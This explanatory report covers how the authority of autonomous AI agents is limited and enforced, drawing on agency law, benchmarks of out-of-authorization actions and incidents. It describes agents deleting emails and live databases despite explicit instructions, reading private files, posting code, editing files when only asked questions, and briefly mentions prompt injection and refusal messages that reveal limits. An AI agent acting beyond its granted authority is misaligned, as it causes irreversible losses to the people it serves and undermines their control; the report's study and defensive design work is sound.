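# Monitoring and enforcing the limited authority of autonomous AI agents

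## What does it mean to give an AI agent limited authority?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through other software. It can place an order for printer paper, for example, where a chatbot might only draft the order for a person to place. Companies and individuals now let agents read their mail, spend their money and change their files. They usually want to limit what agents may do, and they often write those limits in ordinary sentences.

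*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how engineers build an AI agent from a language model by adding a way to break a goal into smaller tasks, a store of memory, and access to outside services. The software around the model, which gives it instructions and carries out its requests, is called the harness or, as in Kolt's paper, scaffolding. A tool call is a single request to an outside service, such as one to send a message or pay a bill. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. AutoGPT, an early agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could already do this.

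The principal is the person or organization that gives the agent its authority and on whose behalf it acts. The operator deploys the agent, configures it and can stop it. A firm that runs its own purchasing software is both. A shopper who uses an agent hosted by a technology company is only the principal, and the shopper and the company may want different things. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the operator has a deal with that seller. The purchase respects the user's price limit, but the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

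Suppose a company gives an agent the job of keeping its office stocked. The agent may buy office supplies from approved vendors, up to $500 an order and $2,000 a month, and it must ask before using a new vendor. This is a grant of authority, and its scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. An order outside the scope is an out-of-authorization action whether or not it does any harm. For example, the agent exceeds its authority if it spends $520 on a single order of paper, even if the office badly needed it.

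### Authority and capability

An agent's authority is what it is allowed to do, which can easily differ from its capability, or what it is able to do. For example, an agent that tidies a mailbox needs access to it, and that access often lets the agent delete messages, whether or not the owner wants it to. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, observe that people maintain this distinction through rules, professional norms and personal accountability. In software, the distinction exists only where somebody has built it with access controls and checks on each action, and without these a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

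This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 messages. Yue noticed while it was happening, could not stop it from her phone, and ran to the computer that hosted it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, and that Yue attributed the failure to the agent losing her original instruction in the real one.

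Both reports rest on Yue's own posts, and one case doesn't show how often agents do this. Yue's instruction withheld the authority to delete but left the agent able to do so. That instruction was the only safeguard, and it dropped out of the text the model was working from. If the agent had been given read-only access, it could not have deleted anything even after losing the instruction.

### Express, implied and apparent authority

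Lawyers have worked on the limits of delegated power for much longer than engineers have. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American common law on agency. An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, assents to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Because software cannot agree to anything, Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, do not apply agency law directly to AI agents but treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Used this way, agency law provides a vocabulary that computer science mostly lacks.

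Actual authority is authority as between principal and agent. A human agent has it when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants the act done. It includes express authority to do what the principal said to do, and implied authority to do whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent who must drive a package across the country and may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf without further instruction.

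Implied authority also has limits. In another of the casebook's examples, a collector engages an agent to buy some first-edition gaming books. The agent may sign the purchase contract. But the seller is the collector's old school bully and has slipped in a clause sending any claims over the bullying to arbitration, which the agent has no authority to accept. The office purchasing agent will meet milder versions of this problem at every online checkout. It can accept a stationer's delivery terms, because doing so is incidental to buying paper, but it probably can't accept a two-year subscription to the stationer's premium service on the same basis.

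Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. According to an EBSCO research guide, it can bind the principal to a contract even when the agent exceeded its actual authority. Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered from one stationer for a year, through the company's account, in amounts up to $500. On Monday the company cuts the limit to $200 but tells only the agent. On Tuesday the agent orders $450 worth of toner. It has no actual authority to place the order, but the stationer has no way of knowing that and can reasonably ship the toner and bill the company. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, so the company needs to tell the stationer too. If the buyer is software, a court might reach the same result on different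 legal grounds, but the stationer would have the same reasons to rely on the order.

### Why an instruction leaves part of the scope implied

Desai and Riedl give the example of an employer who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says that it is urgent and must reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the document was urgent and the employer gave no other direction.

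Their earlier paper describes a similar errand with a $100 spending limit. A $150 shipment would then probably exceed the agent's authority, and a human agent would have to cover the $50 difference. Adding a limit can therefore change whether the same payment is authorized. Even with the limit, the agent has to choose between a courier at $95 and the mail at $75, and Riedl and Desai think the courier would likely count as reasonable.

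A principal can close the gaps in an agent's instructions by writing more only if the agent's world is small enough. A chess program perceives only the board and knows only the legal moves, so its designer can specify the goal completely. An agent that acts on the open internet meets situations that nobody listed. Even with detailed and unambiguous instructions, it must decide how to apply them to the facts at the moment it acts. Longer instructions also take more time to write, and past some point the principal might as well do the job alone. Kolt adds that principals sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect the agent to be better placed to decide when the time comes.

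Agency law fills gaps in a principal's instructions with what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take the principal to want, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty. It sometimes also requires the agent to go back and ask. What fills these gaps for an AI agent is less clear. Bucci and Lu hold that automated systems do not replicate this kind of judgment and act as far as their rules permit. That describes older software well but not language models, which constantly fill in what a request leaves out. Riedl and Desai argue that training models to follow instructions has made them better at filling in these omissions.

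The difficulty is whether the agent fills the gap in its instructions as the principal would have. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They point out that the right behavior is not obvious when eggs are scarce, because the buyer has to weigh a high price against going without a staple. This seems right, and there is no exact limit to a reasonable price for eggs, but most people sent to buy them would have checked with whoever sent them at a price well below $31.

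### Which limits software can check

The purchasing agent's grant takes one sentence to state, and its parts differ a good deal in how far a program could enforce them.

| Limit | What software can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved vendors | Whether the seller's account is on the list | Whether an outside merchant selling through an approved vendor's website counts |
| $500 an order | Whether the total, with tax and shipping, is above $500 | Whether two $450 orders on one afternoon are really one purchase |
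| $2,000 a month | Whether this order would push the running total above $2,000 | Very little, once someone has decided how to count refunds |
| Ask before using a new vendor | Whether a manager's approval is on record | Whether that approval covered one order or all later ones |
| Office supplies | Whether the item's catalog category is on a list | Whether a coffee machine, a desk chair or a gift card is an office supply |

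The money limits are the easiest to check. If the agent has already spent *S* dollars this month and proposes an order of *x* dollars, the order meets both limits if *x* ≤ 500 and *S* + *x* ≤ 2,000. The monthly test requires a record of every order, including those placed by sub-agents. Without a shared total, five sub-agents that each place one $500 order will spend $2,500 without breaking the order limit. The Restatement lets an agent appoint a sub-agent only if the agent has authority to do so, and Bucci and Lu recommend that each delegation pass on no more authority than the task requires. For example, a sub-agent that compares prices doesn't need authority to buy.

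"Office supplies" is harder to enforce. The company can replace the phrase with a list of catalog categories that software can check, but whoever writes the list must judge what counts as office supplies in advance, knowing less about the particular purchase. The list might leave out an extension cord the office needs and allow an executive chair under "furniture." According to Bucci and Lu, technical permissions generally express less than the intentions behind them, so a system can stay within its permissions and still depart from what the principal meant.

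The checkable limits are useful even where they do not settle the question, because they cap the cost of poor judgment. Even if the agent completely misreads "office supplies", it can spend at most $2,000 a month on things the company does not want, as long as the monthly limit holds.

### What delegation costs the principal

Economists study the same arrangement as the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another, their goals differ, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Kolt puts information asymmetry first among the difficulties. Before delegating, an employer knows less about a candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and afterwards the employer may struggle to tell whether the work was done well. Similarly, a company may not know before deploying a general-purpose AI assistant whether it can handle purchasing. If the assistant then buys $480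 of toner, the invoice will not show that another approved vendor charged $310, or that a dozen cartridges were already in the storeroom.

In their classic 1976 paper on the theory of the firm, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of delegating authority, which they called agency costs, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to observe and restrict the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to give assurances, for example by paying for an audit or posting money that it forfeits if it misbehaves. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

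For the purchasing agent, monitoring is the time a clerk spends reading the order log, and residual loss includes the $170 overpaid for toner. Bonding is harder to apply because a software agent has no money to post. Any assurance has to come from a company behind it, such as a developer that pays for testing or offers a warranty.

The definition matters because the aim should be to keep the sum low, and eliminating residual loss can raise it. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and spends ten hours a month checking orders, monitoring costs $300, or 15 percent of what the agent is allowed to spend. The checks are worthwhile only if they prevent more than $300 of waste a month.

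### Control before, during and after an action

A principal can control an agent before, during and after its work. Before the agent acts, the principal sets its permissions. The company might give the purchasing agent a login that works only at approved vendors and a payment card that declines anything above $500. During the work, the principal can monitor the agent or require approval for some actions. A manager might watch the orders as they go out, or an order to a new vendor might wait until the manager approves it. Afterwards, the company can review the month's orders, return what it did not want, penalize the responsible party where possible, and narrow or revoke the agent's authority.

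Sanctions change most when the agent is software. A human agent who exceeds their authority can lose pay, become personally liable for the deal and, if disloyal, owe punitive damages. Desai and Riedl find no counterpart to these penalties in the standard computer-science account of agents, and Kolt also doubts that incentives designed for people will work on AI agents.

Revocation carries over to software agents, but its timing needs care. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. For software, Bucci and Lu want the system to check permission at each action, because one that checks only at login will let an agent keep spending after the company has withdrawn its permission. If the check cannot run, they want the system to refuse the action. Even then, an order can go out at the same instant the company withdraws permission, so someone has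 to decide in advance whether that order stands.

How much a principal can rely on reviewing an agent's actions afterwards depends on which actions the principal can undo. Unwanted paper can go back to the vendor, so a review at the end of the month may be enough for most of the purchasing agent's orders. Deleted mail may be impossible to recover, so an owner who cares about it needs a control that applies before the agent deletes anything.

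## How often do agents exceed their authority, and when?

Researchers cannot easily measure how often AI agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, because they would need to know what each principal permitted and everything the agent then did. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own internal traffic for agents that exceed their authority, but outsiders cannot study those records, as Lim and Neo point out in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026).

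The available evidence comes from tests and incident records. In a test, researchers give agents a fixed set of tasks and count the violations, so the rate is exact but depends on the choice of tasks. Incident records describe real deployments but include only failures that somebody noticed and made public.

### How AuthorizationBench works

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called AuthorizationBench. Its opening example is a milder version of what happened to Summer Yue. Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing important. This run would pass most agent safety tests, which check for harm such as leaked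 data or lost money, but it would fail AuthorizationBench because Emily asked only for suggestions.

Each task in AuthorizationBench has an "authorization contract" with three parts: an instruction, which is the principal's request in ordinary language; completion criteria; and a list of out-of-authorization actions, which are specific things the principal did not authorize. The agent never sees this list. In one task, the principal asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there. In one run of this task, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authority.

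A run completes the task if it meets at least one completion criterion, and it is out of authorization if it includes at least one listed action. A language model judges the two questions separately. The out-of-authorization rate is then:

*runs with at least one listed action ÷ all runs*

The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 variants by changing one feature at a time, such as the domain (for example, from travel to healthcare), whether the violation does direct harm, or the pressure on the agent to exceed its instructions. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten domains.

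The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated mail, shops, files and other services. Access controls do not block the listed actions, because the researchers want to see whether the agent refrains from actions it could take. The agent can always finish the job within scope. The run continues after the job is finished, so that the researchers can see whether the agent does anything extra. If the agent asks a question, a simulated principal answers it, agreeing to steps that are in scope and refusing others, but never volunteering a warning.

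Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before acting. They also used three harnesses: OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

### One run in five

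Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| | Within authority | Out of authorization | Share out of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5,118 | 1,209 | 19.1% |
| Task not completed | 431 | 106 | 19.7% |
| All runs | 5,549 | 1,315 | 19.2% |

Agents that finished the task were about as likely to have exceeded their authority as agents that failed, so a principal who checks only whether the task was finished will learn almost nothing about whether the agent kept to its limits. In one failed run, the user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

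Of the 1,315 runs in which agents exceeded their authority, 481 (36.6 percent) came from tasks where the violation, like that of Emily's agent, did no direct harm. Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the violation would do direct harm. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so would do harm and 20.8 percent when it would not, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. If agents were mainly avoiding harm, the gap would probably be larger.

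The 19.2 percent rate could be too high or too low for any particular office. Every task is based on a case in which an agent really did overstep, and every task contains some pressure to do it again. An office purchasing agent that reorders the same paper every Monday faces much less pressure. But the judge counts only the listed actions, so an agent that oversteps in a way nobody anticipated passes the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The comparisons within the test are more informative than the overall rate.

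The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. Agents stayed within their authority and finished the task in 75.7 percent of these runs. If the runs were independent, an agent would do this in all three about 43 percent of the time (0.757³). The actual figure was 63.6 percent, which means that failures cluster in particular combinations of agent and task. A company deciding whether its purchasing agent can handle a certain job would therefore learn more from testing it on that job several times than from its average score on other jobs.

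The model's verdicts seem fairly reliable. A person who labeled 100 runs without seeing those verdicts matched all of the model's completion labels and 97 of its authorization labels. In one disagreement, a principal had asked an agent to send a booking agent the dates of past performances, and the agent added the venue, city and ticket tier. The person labeled this as going beyond the request and the model did not, a case on which reasonable managers might also disagree.

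### Do more capable models keep to their limits?

AuthorizationBench gives little reason to expect that agents will stop exceeding their authority as models improve. Across its 24 configurations, the task completion rate did not correlate with the rate of exceeding authorization. The average rate of exceeding authorization was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high effort (19.1 percent), though individual models moved in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent.

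Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* that more capable models exceed their authority more often. They wrote 648 tasks that can each be completed by authorized but laborious steps or by a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorized to take. In one example, an agent has all the contact details it needs to draft a follow-up email, but also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Among the 13 models they tested, violation rates ranged from 2.9 percent of runs for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 60.5 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models that completed at least 90 percent of tasks all had rates between 43 and 61 percent.

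These two results conflict less than they appear to. In AuthorizationBench, 20 of the 24 configurations completed more than 92 percent of tasks, so competence varied too little to show much correlation with overstepping. The models that Cao and colleagues tested ranged from 27 percent (Llama 4 Maverick) to 93 percent. The evidence suggests that very weak agents overstep less because they do less. For example, a purchasing agent that cannot work the checkout page cannot overspend. Among agents good enough to deploy, competence seems to be a poor guide to which ones will stay within bounds.

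The same caution applies to any change that appears to make an agent safer. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a harness that writes a plan and then carries it out, its violation rate fell from 61 to 8 percent. Most of this apparent improvement came from the agent no longer doing its task, since the completion rate among runs that stayed within bounds also fell, from 94 to 23 percent.

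The highest of these rates are hard to trust because Cao and colleagues selected tasks that tended to produce violations. They tried each task eight times with two models and kept it only if at least two of the trials produced a violation. One of the two models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later did worst on the benchmark, so its own failures helped determine which tasks it was tested on. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate how common violations are in ordinary deployments. They also found at least one run that finished within bounds for 86 percent of the tasks they analyzed, so most violations were avoidable. A human reviewer, however, judged the permitted route feasible in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks.

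### How wording and the harness change the rate

Principals have some influence over how often their agents overstep, because much depends on whether they state the limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write and manage software, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing some obvious trash, two project files, and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the password file.

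Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. In these paired scenarios, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request included that statement, but did so at a rate of 17.1 percent when it didn't. Removing the statement also raised the rate for every model they compared, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

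Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test designers, since an agent that can read the boundary in the prompt no longer has to work it out. The result is encouraging for principals, because a few sentences about scope removed nearly all of the measured violations in short coding tasks. It may not hold in longer jobs. Yue also stated her limit, but she thought her agent lost the instruction partway through. The office-supplies example also shows that no statement of scope covers every purchase in advance.

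The harness also made a large difference. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent. Claude Code and the two similar products from OpenAI and Google were more permissive and had rates between 5.4 and 27.7 percent. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the harness.

Yet the three harnesses in AuthorizationBench had similar average rates, from 18.1 percent for OpenHands to 19.7 percent for the highest. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues gave all three the same task materials, business tools and principal to consult, while Qu and colleagues compared whole products with different policies on when to stop and ask. If so, a company choosing between products should look first at those policies. The harness did matter for some models in AuthorizationBench. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority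 in 13.5 percent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's.

*SNARE* (2026), another test of coding agents, covers four products and five models in 10,000 runs and reports unauthorized actions in 19.5 percent of ordinary tasks. This is almost exactly the AuthorizationBench figure, but probably by coincidence, since the two teams designed their tasks differently and either could have changed its rate by adjusting the strength of the temptations.

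| Test | Tasks | What counts as a violation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 286 tasks in ten domains, based on 44 real cases | An action on a list that the principal did not authorize | 10.5–26.6%, by configuration |
| Cao and colleagues | 648 tasks in seven domains, each with a tempting shortcut | A listed action beyond professional norms or stated policy | 2.9–60.5%, by model |
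| Qu and colleagues | 500 coding scenarios | An out-of-scope change, or an out-of-scope look at sensitive files | 0.2–27.7%, by product and model |
| *SNARE* | Coding tasks from a pool of 1,000 scenarios | An unauthorized action alongside the requested task | 19.5% overall |

### Ordinary pressures

Zhang and colleagues sorted the pressures in their tasks into 14 kinds, only two of which involve an attacker. The other twelve are everyday circumstances that the office purchasing agent could easily face. Its instruction may be vague about where to stop, like "keep the office stocked." A manager may have told it last month to buy whatever a conference needed, and the conference is now over. It may find an urgent-looking note about the printer lease next to the paper order. The approved vendor's checkout may take ten steps when another site's takes one. Or a colleague with no authority over purchasing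 may say that nobody would mind a better coffee machine.

The two malicious kinds of pressure are forms of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent will read to redirect it. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious or ordinary. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.6 percent of runs under malicious pressure and in 23.5 percent under ordinary pressure. The rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models and all three harnesses, and the overall difference is too large to attribute to chance.

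One possible explanation is that developers have trained their models to distrust planted commands, and a colleague's friendly suggestion does not look like one. A company that protects its agent only against attackers does not address colleagues' suggestions, the more common source of violations in this test. Attackers may still be at least as dangerous as colleagues, because the test used a limited range of malicious text and a determined attacker can keep trying new wording.

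Lim and Neo studied how often coding agents treat a question as an instruction. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway through and had a language model continue it in the role of the user. This simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, and never asked for a change. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. DeepSeek's model, for example, replied "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally" when asked how feasible something was.

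A language model also judged these sessions, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person did not regard as a real change. Lim and Neo kept the stricter standard, which counts such edits. By the person's standard, only a little over half of the flagged sessions would count, although ten verdicts are too few to be confident of this. The users' requests can also be ambiguous. "Why is this slow?" is sometimes a polite way to ask for a repair, and a human assistant might take it that way too. The safer response is to explain the cause and offer to fix it, since an unwanted explanation does less harm than an unwanted change to several files.

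Lim and Neo used real sessions because models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. The precaution seems to have worked. They asked a judge to compare transcripts with other real sessions and pick the more realistic one. It chose the continued sessions 42 percent of the time, the original sessions 43 percent, and scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29 percent. The model under test voiced some uncertainty about whether its situation was artificial in five of their 900 runs, which included two other kinds of scenario. AuthorizationBench relies on invented records and simulated services, so its rates may be too low if models are more careful when they suspect a test.

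The kind of violation also changes over the course of a job. Cao and colleagues found that agents most often exceeded their authority by looking at data they didn't need, usually in the first half of a run. Agents that widened the task or continued past its intended end usually did so in the second half. The purchasing agent would be more likely to read the company's payroll file before choosing a printer than after ordering it, and more likely to arrange an unrequested maintenance plan after ordering it.

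### Does it help if the agent asks first?

In AuthorizationBench, agents consulted the simulated principal before completing the task in 31.8 percent of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of these runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, the odds of a violation were 40 percent lower when the agent had consulted the principal. Violations were less likely after consultation for every model at both effort settings and in every harness.

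The result does not establish that requiring agents to ask would cut violations by about a third, because the agents themselves decided when to ask. A configuration that is cautious in general may both ask more and overstep less, with neither causing the other. Some tasks also make it obvious that a decision belongs to the principal, and an agent may find those easier to handle properly whether or not it asks. Adjusting for domain does not rule out this explanation, since two tasks in the same domain can be very different.

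The agent asked the principal at least one question in 313 of the out-of-authorization runs, but in 214 of those, every question came after the first violation and so could not have prevented it. Asking early might therefore help more than the raw gap suggests, or the agents that ask early might have been careful anyway.

A comparison between models also suggests that consulting the principal more often does not necessarily lead to less overstepping. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the principal in 45.6 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 percent, yet they overstepped at similar overall rates, about 18 and 20 percent. Gemini almost never overstepped when it had consulted the principal, but it did so too rarely to make much difference to its overall rate.

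Researchers could settle the matter with an experiment. They would run the same agents on the same tasks, require the agents to ask before any doubtful action in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and compare the violation rates. Real people would need to answer the questions, because the simulated principal in AuthorizationBench is always available and always refuses what is out of scope. A busy manager may reply late, contradict an earlier instruction, or approve a request without reading it after answering many others that day.

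### What public incidents add

The tasks in AuthorizationBench last at most about five minutes and 35 steps, and nobody loses anything when they go wrong. The best evidence of what happens over weeks of use, with real losses, comes from incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. The most common, found in 261 incidents (38 percent), was what they call a boundary violation, in which the agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated.

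All 695 incidents are failures of some sort, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authority across all tasks, including the many that went well. Wang and colleagues could also assign several kinds of failure to one incident, and they define agents broadly. In 170 of the 261 cases, a person was involved at each step. In one of these, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Only the other 91 involved a system that took the lead and acted between points of human involvement, which is closer to the agents in AuthorizationBench.

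The two sources also differ in what they count. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, so they would probably have left out Emily's inbox. More than a third of the violations in AuthorizationBench did no direct harm, and a public database is likely to miss nearly all such violations. They still matter to a principal, because an agent that deletes promotional emails without permission may later delete a contract on the same basis.

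Unlike the tests, the incidents show whether anyone noticed the violation in time. In AuthorizationBench, a judge reads the whole record of every run. Real owners have to find violations themselves, and three cases show how much the outcome can vary.

- Yue watched her agent delete her emails but could not stop it from her phone, which Wang and colleagues class as a failed attempt to intervene.
- In July 2025 a company founder had placed a coding agent made by the software company Replit under an explicit freeze, with no changes allowed. It deleted the company's live database, and he learned of this after the deletion was complete.
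- In 2026 a coding agent at a company called PocketOS was doing a routine task in a test environment. It deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left nobody time to react.

Dramatic losses are more likely to make the news, so we can't tell from these cases how common such events are. The cases do show that noticing a violation is of limited use when the agent acts faster than its owner can. At PocketOS, the agent held a credential that the company had obtained for managing internet domains but that also allowed the agent to delete the live database. As with Yue's inbox, narrower access would have prevented the deletion.

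## How can limits be enforced outside the model?

An agent told in its prompt to spend no more than $500 an order may still exceed that limit. The model chooses its next action from all the text it is given, and the limit is one sentence among product pages, emails and the results of earlier steps. Such instructions often work, and in the coding tests by Qu and colleagues, stating what the user had consented to removed nearly all of the violations. But if the instruction has no effect, or drops out of the text as Summer Yue's did, nothing else stops a $520 order. A payment card that declines charges above $500 blocks the order regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

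In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci argues that a permission is only a recommendation if no component checks it at the moment of action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that instructions in ordinary language are too unreliable to be the only control, partly because a phrase like "private emails" means different things in different contexts. They would keep such instructions as guidance and put firm limits on the files, accounts and services an agent can reach, since an administrator can list those.

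The natural place to check an agent's actions is the tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and that each call has a fixed form, with a tool name and a set of arguments such as a vendor and a price. A program can compare a price of 520 with a limit of 500 and get the same answer every time, which it cannot do with a page of the model's reasoning.

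### One order through a policy gateway

A policy gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks each tool call against rules before carrying it out. Suppose the office purchasing agent decides to buy toner for $450, and its harness sends the order to the gateway.

1. The gateway verifies the credential attached to the call, which establishes which agent is asking and on whose behalf.
2. It looks up the agent's scope and confirms that this agent may place orders, and may place them with this vendor.
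3. It checks the arguments. The total with tax and shipping is below $500, and the catalog category is on the list of office supplies.
4. It checks the budget. The agent has spent $1,300 this month, so this order would bring the total to $1,750, which is below $2,000.
5. It confirms that the grant has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
6. It decides to allow the order, refuse it, or hold it until a manager answers.
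7. It records the request, the decision, the rule behind the decision and the result.

Bucci wants one component to make the decision and another to act on it, so that a reviewer can later compare the decision with the action. The record should also link each order to the grant of authority that permitted it. Otherwise the company may know which agent placed an order but not who authorized it.

Some of these checks may need a language model, for instance to judge whether an item fits a loosely worded scope. *MasDrift* (2026), a test of systems with several agents, treats a failure of the model making this judgment as uncertainty, never as permission.

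An agent can usually try again after an action is refused. Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal and instructs the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that made a mistake finish its job. The message also reveals the limit, so an agent whose $900 order was refused learns that orders below $500 will pass.

### Roles, least privilege and the choice of plan

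Many organizations already use role-based access control, in which an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "purchasing clerk," and then assigns people or programs to it. The administrator can change what fifty clerks may do by editing one role. But the role covers everything a clerk does in a year, perhaps including refunds and adding vendors, so it gives an agent that is only reordering paper far more access than it needs. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that traditional roles cannot express conditions such as the time of day or the device in use.

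Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs. The agent at PocketOS had more permissions than that, and it deleted a live database.

The access a task needs depends on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that least privilege starts with the choice of plan. Suppose the purchasing agent is looking for the cheapest paper. It could compare the approved vendors' catalogs, or it could send the company's order history to an outside price-comparison service. A system might give the second plan only the access it requires and still disclose data that the first plan would have kept inside the company.

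Zhou and Zhang write *G* for the permissions the agent already has and *A(π)* for those that a plan *π* requires. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should first look for one that satisfies:

*A(π) ⊆ G*

The agent's plan should need no authority the agent does not already have. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a wider grant, offer a more limited result or seek clarification. This rule does not rank every pair of plans. For example, one plan might read a sensitive file locally while another sends a less sensitive file to an outside company, and the better choice depends on what the principal cares about.

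### Delegation credentials

The stationer needs a way to know what the agent may order, and a gateway inside the company doesn't provide one. Web services commonly handle this with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one application limited access to an account held elsewhere. For example, a traveler can let a calendar service read their bookings from an airline. The application receives a token, a piece of data that represents the permission, and sends it with each request.

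South and colleagues propose adding two tokens to this system, which already has an ID token that identifies the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. A service that trusts the identity provider can verify all of this before it accepts an order.

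This would help when the company cuts its agent's limit from $500 to $200 and tells only the agent. If every order had to carry a current delegation token, the stationer would see the new limit before shipping $450 worth of toner. South and colleagues similarly argue in their discussion of apparent authority that a third party that can check an agent's authority has less need to infer it from appearances.

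South and colleagues acknowledge that, under their proposal, users may have to sign in separately for each service, the identity provider can learn which services their agents use, and some limits work only if the outside service enforces them. They report no experiment, but *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a related design in which the token lists the permitted actions and resources, and the agent must also prove that it holds a secret key. The system handled all eight planned cases correctly, including valid use, an action outside the scope and a stolen token. These tests show that the software checks the limits written into a token. They did not test whether those limits were the right ones.

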